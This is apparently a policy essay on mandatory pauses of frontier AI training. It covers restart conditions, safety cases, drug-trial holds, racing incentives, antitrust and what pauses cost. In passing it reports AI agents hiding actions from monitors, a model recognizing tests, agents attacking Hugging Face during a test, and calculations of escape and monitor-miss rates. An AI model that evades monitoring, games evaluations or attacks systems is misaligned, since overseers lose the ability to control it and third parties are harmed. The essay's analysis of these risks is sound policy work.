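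In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had also found weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. Before a mandatory pause ends, someone outside the company should repeat the successful attacks on the repaired system. This may not take long, since the methods are already known.

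After a capability threshold triggers a pause, the developer could have a different team run a second evaluation to try to show that the first test overstated the model's ability. Otherwise, if the law allows it, the developer would have to rely on its safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Safety cases for training

A developer could bring this evidence together in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the development of AI systems, including training, as well as their deployment.

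OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted its own frontier training three days later. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

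The main claim in a safety case might be that continuing a training run to the next checkpoint poses an acceptable risk. To support it, the developer would argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that the sandbox would contain it if it tried, and that monitors would catch whatever got through. Each argument needs its own evidence.

Some of that evidence could come from the measures in OpenAI's guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would penalize cheating during training, test the sandbox with checkpoints from frontier runs, and keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. They would track how often a model recognizes a test and block the run if the rate passes a set threshold. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each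 could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. The guidelines don't cover internal use or release.

Even a careful developer would struggle to prove that dangerous failures are rare enough. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that its chance of escaping is below about 1 percent per attempt, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But if the model attempts a million tasks during training, an escape rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 10,000 escapes. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million realistic attempts without an escape.

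Developers use several layers of protection partly to close this gap. If containment fails once in 1,000 attempts and the monitors miss one escape in 20, an unnoticed escape happens once in 20,000 attempts, provided the layers fail independently. If the model can use the same flaw to escape and to hide from the monitors, the rate rises to one in 1,000. The weakness that METR and Redwood found in the monitoring makes this a realistic worry.

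A safety case for training also has to cover future versions of the model, because continuing the run will change it and evidence from one checkpoint may be out of date within days. The developer can repeat the tests at each checkpoint and stop training if the results change sharply, but it still has to predict how much the model could change between tests. If the model often recognizes tests, as Astra reportedly did, its good behavior in them is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

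Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, and in OpenAI's scheme the company's own managers do. The company has since brought in outsiders to examine some of its claims. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence that training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, and check whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if it tried.

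OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge. For a stop order, at least the authority would need to see the unredacted evidence, because otherwise it would be approving a restart on the developer's word.

### Restarting in stages

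The authority can let work resume in stages, as OpenAI did in August when it cleared workloads one by one and put safety research first. An order could first allow only tests and safety training on an isolated network. If those went well, a few employees could use the current version of the model under close monitoring. The developer could then resume a small training run and later the largest one. Each stage should be easy to reverse and should produce evidence for deciding whether to begin the next.

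Restricted internal use can reveal problems that tests miss, as it did when OpenAI saw failures in its long-horizon model that its existing evaluations had not captured. But a model doing real work may have access to real systems, while a model in training can stay in a sealed environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving from sandboxed research to employee use and then to release, with a safety review before each move. More sandboxed training may be the safer first stage if the main danger is that the model will escape during real work, but restricted internal use of the current version may be safer if the danger is that further training will make the model more capable.

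A short trial can still miss rare failures. If 20 employees each run 50 sessions a day for two weeks, they complete 14,000 sessions. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 sessions has about a 94 percent chance of appearing in that trial, but one that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has only about a 13 percent chance. The authority therefore needs to be able to move a model back a stage without starting a new case.

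### Clinical holds on drug trials

US drug regulators have for decades ended pauses once certain conditions are met. Under 21 CFR 312.42, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one already under way (Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, 2010).

FDA can put an early trial of an investigational new drug (IND) on hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, the investigators are unqualified, or the brochure about the drug is misleading or incomplete, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. It can also do so if it has too little information to assess the risks. Later trials can be put on hold for any of these reasons, or because the plan clearly can't meet its objectives. If Congress let regulators pause AI development for lack of information,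 that would be a big change, because FDA doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous, while the Secretary of Commerce would need at least a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk.

A company's application normally takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it unless the agency objects, as Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) explains. After a hold, however, the company can't proceed until FDA notifies it that it may.

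To end the hold, the company must respond to every problem in FDA's letter. According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), this may require, for example, further studies or changes to the manufacturing process. By law, FDA must answer in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete response. It has 14 days to tell the company that a response is incomplete, in which case the 30-day period doesn't start. A company that learns on day 14 that its response is incomplete and takes ten days to complete it may not get an answer until day 54. If FDA misses the deadline, it contacts the company and records the reason, but the hold remains.

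FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* reports that the agency's drug center received 1,410 initial applications in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, about 9 percent, on hold within 30 days. In fiscal year 2022, the center had 380 holds of all kinds, its highest total in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet. Companies sent FDA 239 to 344 responses to holds a year between fiscal years 2020 and 2025. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that the agency answered 263 of the 288 responses from fiscal year 2024 on time, or 91 percent, just above its goal of 90 percent.

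These figures don't show how many holds FDA lifted, because an answer may keep the hold in place. FDA does not appear to publish regular statistics on how many holds it lifts or how long they last. Individual cases give a rough idea of the length. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* lists a hold on a gene therapy from Astellas that lasted about seven months, from June 2022 to January 2023. Lists of lifted holds make the typical hold look shorter than it is, because they leave out holds that never end. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year, FDA may consider making the application inactive, so a project can end without anyone deciding that the drug was too dangerous.

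### The gain-of-function pause

The US pause on some gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger traits, ended in a different way. On October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding, including private funding, to stop voluntarily, but privately funded laboratories could legally continue.

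The pause did not cover testing of natural strains unless researchers expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted 21 of its projects as initially affected and later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS.

NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a process for reviewing projects individually. Experts would review any proposed work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential before the department funded it. Among other things, they would ask whether the laboratory could do the work safely and whether a less risky method would answer the same question. The process applied to any such pathogen, not just the three viruses covered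 by the pause.

The pause lasted three years partly because it had no end date. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy, so a laboratory couldn't end it by improving its own safety. The government commissioned a large study of risks and benefits, held public meetings, and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for recommendations. The board delivered its final report in May 2016, halfway through the 38-month pause. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, shortly before a change of administration, and the department took another 11 months to adopt its own process.

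In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federally funded research of this kind, to last at least until officials finished a new policy. This time they had 120 days to write it.

### Ending too early, or never

A pause can fail by ending before anyone knows whether the model is safe, or by continuing after officials no longer have a good reason for it. A fixed term makes it less likely that a pause will go on too long, but more likely that it will end too soon. A 90-day limit with no renewal would have ended the gain-of-function pause in January 2015, long before the risk study was ready. With renewals, that pause, which lasted 1,159 days, would have needed 13 terms of up to 90 days. Officials would have had to justify continuing it 12 times, and after May 2016 they could no longer have said they were waiting for the board's advice.

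Requiring a fresh finding at each renewal helps only if officials have to add something new. Otherwise they can reuse the last finding with a new date. A law could require them to report what they have learned since then, which tests remain and when those tests will finish. But if the tests are inconclusive, officials may be unable to make a fresh finding of danger even if the danger is real. One solution is to let the authority renew the pause once on the grounds that the question is still open, provided testing is under way, and to require a finding of danger for any later renewal. Under terms like those in the FRONTIER Act, a pause could then last 45 + 90 + 90 = 225 days without conclusive evidence. Days on which the developer withheld access to the model would not count toward the limit, so it couldn't avoid testing by waiting for the order to expire.

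The conditions for ending a pause must also be achievable. On September 16, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. If an order required proof that a model was fully aligned, the developer might never meet it. A developer could work toward a requirement that an outside team make 3,000 escape attempts without success. That may be the wrong test, though, so the authority should be able to change it if it explains what new evidence justifies the change.

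How useful a deadline for the authority is depends on what happens when the authority misses it. FDA was late with 25 of its 288 answers for fiscal year 2024. If a missed deadline had automatically lifted the hold, some of those trials might have started with unsolved safety problems. The hold stays in place instead, so the company bears the cost of FDA's delay. For AI, a missed deadline could allow the developer to move to the next restricted stage but not to resume everything. For example, the developer might let 20 employees use the model on an isolated network while the largest training run stayed on hold. If the authority was still late after another 30 days, a judge could decide whether the pause should continue.

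An agency needs enough qualified staff to meet any such deadline. The FDA's performance goals come with fees from drug companies that help pay for its reviews. An AI agency with the same 30-day limit but only a few evaluators would probably have to choose between missing the deadline and approving restarts it hadn't properly examined.

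## Whether pauses should be compulsory when rivals may keep working

A developer that must meet conditions before ending a pause will also be watching its rivals. Anthropic announced in late November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and says the newest leads a ranking of coding agents. The contrast suggests that a developer can't count on its rivals to wait. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's caution was expensive, because nobody has published figures on what the company lost.

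Politicians and executives disagree about whether the law should force AI developers to pause. Senator Sanders, whose bill with Representative Casar would require a pause, compares the situation to racing toward a cliff and says the driver should brake, not just ease off the gas, according to Common Dreams. Representative Ro Khanna wants to pause self-improving AI and hold developers liable for illegal acts by their models, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause but wants Congress to impose his proposed speed limit. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "HOAX", though his administration issued the only compulsory stop so far.

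### The case for compulsion

A developer that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage and helps its rivals. The leading laboratories seem to accept this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that in July 2026 they signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Competition can also make a developer less careful than it meant to be. Alaga and Schuett give the example of Google, which said after OpenAI released ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

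A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Charlie Bullock, policy director at the research group LawAI, also doubts the company's newer promises. He agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, its October draft, contained none of them. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has said that getting his proposals passed will be a top priority, so the company's position on 2027 bills will be a fair test of Bullock's prediction.

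The third argument is that most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. In his first essay, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if a company worth $1 trillion caused $3 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a third of the loss, even if every victim sued and won. Khanna's liability rule would make developers more careful about smaller harms, but it couldn't make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe.

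Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks developers already have a strong reason to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That incentive may work for a model that deletes its user's files, but it works less well when the victim isn't a customer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

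### A race between two developers

Two developers can end up in a race that neither wants, as an invented example shows. Suppose A and B have each found a dangerous capability in their newest model. If both continue, each earns 10. If both pause, each earns 9, because sales come later. A developer that continues alone earns 14, and its paused rival earns 3. Each project that continues also carries a risk of disaster, which costs each developer 3 on average and the public 20.

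| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 4, public loses 40 | A gets 11, B gets 0, public loses 20 |
| **A pauses** | A gets 0, B gets 11, public loses 20 | A gets 9, B gets 9, public loses nothing |

If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 11 by continuing and 9 by pausing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both continue and each gets 4, although each would have got 9 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

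Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 5 on any developer that continues. A developer that continues then gets −1 if its rival also continues and 6 if the rival pauses. Pausing still gets it 0 and 9, so pausing is better in both cases. Each developer ends up with 9 instead of 4, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for a law that restricts it. The fine has to be more than 4 to work, or more than 8 if inspectors catch only half of all violations.

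The result changes if developers would suffer more of the harm themselves. If each project's risk reduced each developer's payoff by 6 instead of 3, continuing alone would yield 8, less than the 9 from a joint pause. Each developer would then prefer to pause if it trusted the other to do so. If the other continued, it would continue too, because continuing would yield −2 and pausing would yield −3. Developers in this position need proof that their rival has stopped more than they need a fine, and embedded evaluators might provide that proof. The case for compulsory pauses is therefore strongest for harms that developers could cause without suffering much themselves.

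### Objections and replies

Officials who can order a pause may make mistakes or abuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, Freedom Bunker reports. The June directive gives his complaint some support, because the Commerce Department cited what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". A law could reduce this danger, though not remove it, by requiring detailed reasons and quick court review. But if officials have no such power, executives whom voters can't remove decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

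Large firms may shape the rules to shut out small ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspects that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also objects to letting a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules. But a stop order would do little to protect the leaders, because it would most likely fall on one of them, and developers below the computing threshold would be exempt. The objection is stronger against fixed costs such as permanent assessors, which a growing company would have to start paying for just as it began to challenge the leaders.

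Firms could also misuse the tests that trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, or that a lagging developer might do so to catch up. They would rely on transparent tests and whistleblowers to prevent this.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project see a different danger of capture in Amodei's plan. They expect that companies could continue dangerous work with official approval, since nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future. This is an argument against judging models one at a time, but it doesn't support leaving companies alone. A moratorium would avoid the problem.

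A pause may drive work abroad or into secrecy. Moving a frontier training run abroad is difficult because it needs thousands of scarce chips and a very large power supply. Hiding work inside a company may be easier, since staff could run forbidden experiments on chips assigned to permitted work. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could cut off a developer's computing during a pause, but that wouldn't stop a developer with its own data centers. Evaluators embedded in the company would have a better chance of noticing forbidden work, provided they could see the computing records.

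A pause also delays the benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A 90-day pause would then cause about 25,000 deaths. If the danger were an epidemic that would kill 10 million people, the pause would have to lower the chance of that epidemic by more than a quarter of a percentage point to prevent more deaths than it caused. The pause would cause fewer deaths if the order let medical researchers keep using the model on an isolated network.

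The value of a pause depends on what developers do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its six-week delay. It is unclear from the total how serious the issues were, but the company seems to have had plenty of useful work to do.

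Finally, progress may jump when a pause ends. Alaga and Schuett point out that developers could keep improving their methods on small models and then apply all the improvements at once. If better methods double what a given amount of computing can achieve each year, a developer that resumes large runs after six months will get about 41 percent more from the same amount of computing. The step up from the last tested model would be larger, even if the new model were no more capable than it would have been without the pause. An authority could limit the jump by restricting research on capabilities during the pause or by letting work resume in stages.

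### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's proposal from 2023 would have all the main developers stop together, so that none would lose its place by being careful. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on their own similar models.
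4. The developer of the failed model investigates the cause and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who warns the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on a restart |
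|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Anyone who publishes the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer of the failed model | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
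| Required pausing | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing barely changes the payoffs in the race, because bad publicity is the only penalty. A pausing agreement adds a contractual penalty, but a developer can pay it and keep working, and the penalty doesn't apply to companies that never signed. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign such an agreement. They consider a mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would help and what developers would accept. In the long run they want the law to require pauses, partly because that is the only option that gives a democratic government a part in the decision.

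"Coordinated Pausing" (2023) described ARC Evals as the only organization that could serve as the mutual auditor. ARC Evals, now called METR, has since examined both Anthropic's models and OpenAI's safeguards. But neither company has publicly agreed to stop work if METR finds a danger at the other.

### The antitrust problem

A joint pause may be illegal if the developers arrange it themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a slowdown among competitors can look like an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that if a court sees a bare restriction of output, the agreement is illegal *per se*, whatever its purpose or effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the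 harms.

Neither test makes safety an easy defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

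Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged slowdown deal. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they filed the case on September 18 and claim that most of the coordination happened on September 12. That day, Amodei published his first essay, and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed it. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They will have to prove an agreement, and publicly supporting the same idea may not amount to one. Google's later launches also make it harder to argue that Google slowed down.

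Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. US antitrust law generally protects that kind of lobbying. A developer that stops because of a valid government order isn't conspiring with its competitors, so a compulsory pause largely avoids the antitrust problem of a private agreement.

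*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the idea a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the two federal antitrust agencies under President Biden, also see no need for an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

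Much of this agreement is about sharing information rather than pausing together, so it is less helpful than it sounds. In 2014 the agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, one developer could probably warn another about a new jailbreak. Mondaq puts discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of development much closer to the legal limit, and companies would have to settle those matters to agree on a joint pause. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it, but such talks don't commit any company to pause.

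In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts about an agreement to slow AI development (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Nearly all opposed an antitrust exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. New guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

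How developers describe their plan may affect its chances in court. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks they made trouble for themselves by calling it a slowdown, when they could have presented it as joint work on safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that the law should protect such agreements because preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. No court seems to have considered this argument in an AI case.

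Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid the antitrust problem by making separate commitments to an auditor, which would pass on warnings. They say they are not antitrust experts. The idea is riskier than they assume, because US courts have sometimes found a conspiracy among competitors that dealt with a shared intermediary and not with each other, when each joined on the understanding that the others would too. Developers would probably want that understanding, because none of them wants to pause alone.

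European law is no more permissive, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner emissions technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. The case shows that starting with a worthwhile joint project doesn't protect competitors from a fine. It is a poor comparison for a pause meant to reduce harm, though, because the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been. Europe's top antitrust official has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

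### Rivals abroad

An American law could fine developer A in the payoff table, but probably not developer B if B were in China. A would then pause and get 0, while B continued and got 11. The public would still be better off facing one dangerous project instead of two, but A's government might not want a foreign rival to own the remaining one.

One of Amodei's main reasons for opposing a pause is that rivals may keep working. He estimates that US laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. His estimate isn't neutral, because his company competes with Chinese developers and benefits from limits on them. The gap may also differ between capabilities such as coding and cyberattacks. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was overblown. They expected any pause to be too short to matter, and believed that Chinese companies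 lacked chips and feared their own government's reaction to powerful language models.

A pause's effect on the American lead depends on its scope. An order against a single model could delay its developer by months, but the United States would keep most of its lead if other American laboratories continued working. An industry-wide pause would reduce the lead directly, and under the renewal rule suggested earlier, it could last up to 225 days without conclusive evidence. That is more than seven months, which is longer than the lower end of Amodei's estimate.

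Chinese developers might not continue at full speed during an American pause, because some of them may learn from American models, for example by training on their outputs, a method called distillation. If half of their progress came from copying new American releases, a six-month pause might narrow the American lead by only about three months. Amodei wants to block unauthorized distillation and keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they also give China less reason to join one. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared his plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

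In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders' next meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered anything like an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). An incident channel could let one country warn the other about an escaped model, but it wouldn't oblige either to stop training.

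### Checking that a halt is real

In June Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development and mentioned the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. Those treaties worked partly because inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them. A training run is harder to inspect because companies can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to serve customers.

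The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt, wants governments to be able to jointly halt dangerous AI development and deployment before they need to do so. Its paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) outlines technical measures they could prepare, which it presents as "a starting point for future work". An agreement signed during a crisis would be hard to verify if nobody had already built the means to verify it.

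To verify such a halt, inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. They could start with chipmakers' sales records and confirm them by visiting data centers. They would then need to find out what the chips are doing without learning every trade or military secret on the site, which is probably harder. They would also have to make sure that nobody moved a finished model's weights to a country outside the agreement.

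Inspectors might be able to find a large training run from the size and power use of its site. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer would need about 32,000 such chips to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images and electricity records could help reveal a site of that size. If the developer split the work among ten sites of 4.5 megawatts, each would look much more like an ordinary data center, but the developer would have to link them well enough to train one model.

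Post-training is easier to hide than pretraining because it can start from an existing model and may need far less computing power. Under a treaty that relied on finding large sites, inspectors could therefore detect a new pretraining run but miss post-training that made an existing model more dangerous. To detect the latter, they would need access to smaller data centers and to records of what ran on them, and neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other such access.

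## What a delay costs and who feels it first

A developer that stops a training run usually still has to pay for the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the total cost of their 2026 pauses. But Anthropic went public in November, and its filings give enough detail about its computing, contracts and sales to roughly estimate what its pause cost.

Before anyone receives compensation, the losses fall roughly like this:

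| Who bears the loss | What they lose | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its chips and staff, some sales, part of its lead | Other work for the chips and staff |
| Shareholders | Some profit, or profit that arrives later | Owning shares in rivals too |
| Lenders | Some security, because default is likelier and the chips may sell for less | Guarantees from suppliers |
| Customers | Service, and the time it takes to switch | A second model, refunds |
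| Public | Earlier benefits, some tax revenue | Exceptions for urgent uses |

A stop after release can affect customers within hours, as it did in June, but a stop during pretraining doesn't affect them at first because they have never used the model.

### Idle computing

Take an illustrative developer that uses $10 billion of computing a year for training and research. Six weeks of that computing cost about $1.15 billion. If the developer can put 70 percent of it to other use during a pause, the remaining 30 percent goes to waste:

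$10 billion × 6/52 × 0.30 ≈ $350 million

The loss grows in proportion to the length of the stop and to the share of computing that sits idle.

| Length of stop | 85 percent reused | 70 percent reused | None reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $58 million | $115 million | $385 million |
| 6 weeks | $173 million | $346 million | $1.15 billion |
| 225 days | $925 million | $1.85 billion | $6.2 billion |

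The 85 percent column has some basis in experience, since other models used about 85 percent of the computing that OpenAI withdrew from Astra-class models in August. The last row shows the longest stop that the renewal rule suggested earlier would allow without conclusive evidence.

The $10 billion figure is also fairly realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the annual total would be about $11.9 billion, and the six-week loss at 70 percent reuse would rise to $410 million.

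The same pause will soon cost more. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If two thirds of that pays for training and research, about the same share as in early 2026, a six-week pause would waste roughly $1.6 billion.

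These figures include no loss of value from reusing the computing for other work, but the developer presumably had a reason to prefer the original project. If the substitute work is worth only 80 percent as much, the loss rises from $350 million to about $510 million.

On the other hand, Anthropic doesn't have enough computing capacity for all its customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) says that it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Chips freed by a pause in training could replace some of that. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar of computing it used to serve customers. Extra customers would probably bring in less per dollar, and some training chips may be poorly set up to serve them. Still, a pause that stopped only training could raise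 revenue for a few weeks, and the developer would feel the cost later, when its next model was late.

Idle staff are cheap by comparison. If 100 engineers each cost $1 million a year, six weeks of their time costs about $12 million, and most of them could do useful safety work during the pause.

### Later sales and a smaller lead

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. If a delayed model would have raised this by 10 percent, a six-week pause would mean about $775 million in lost sales. The lost profit is smaller, because Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the developer would lose about $510 million in profit, which brings the total cost of the illustrative pause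 to $860 million.

This assumes that the sales never come back, for example because a successor replaces the model on the date originally planned. If the model instead sells for a full year but starts and ends six weeks late, the developer receives the money six weeks late. The year's sales would be worth about $4.5 billion after those costs, and six weeks' interest on that at 9 percent a year is about $46 million. The total would be about $400 million. So whether sales are lost or delayed can matter more than how many chips sit idle.

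The cost of losing a lead is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by about 46 percent in the third. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', though he also mentions customers' objections to its data retention and possible seasonal effects. If growth had been 60 percent, third-quarter revenue would have been $1.6 billion higher. Anthropic's summer pause may also have slowed growth, and the quarterly figures don't show how much each cause mattered.

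Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he doesn't put a value on either. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that it considers the lead very valuable. As thezvi reads the document, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, work that Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow.

Much of this loss is a gain for someone else. If a customer moves from Anthropic to Google during a pause, Google gains the sale Anthropic loses, so the public loses only to the extent that the customer gets a worse or more expensive service.

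### Contracts that keep charging

By November 10, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, Observer reports. An earlier draft of its prospectus covered $518 billion of planned spending with six partners. About 80 percent of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The first public version of the prospectus contained these terms, as Tom's Hardware describes them:

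| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
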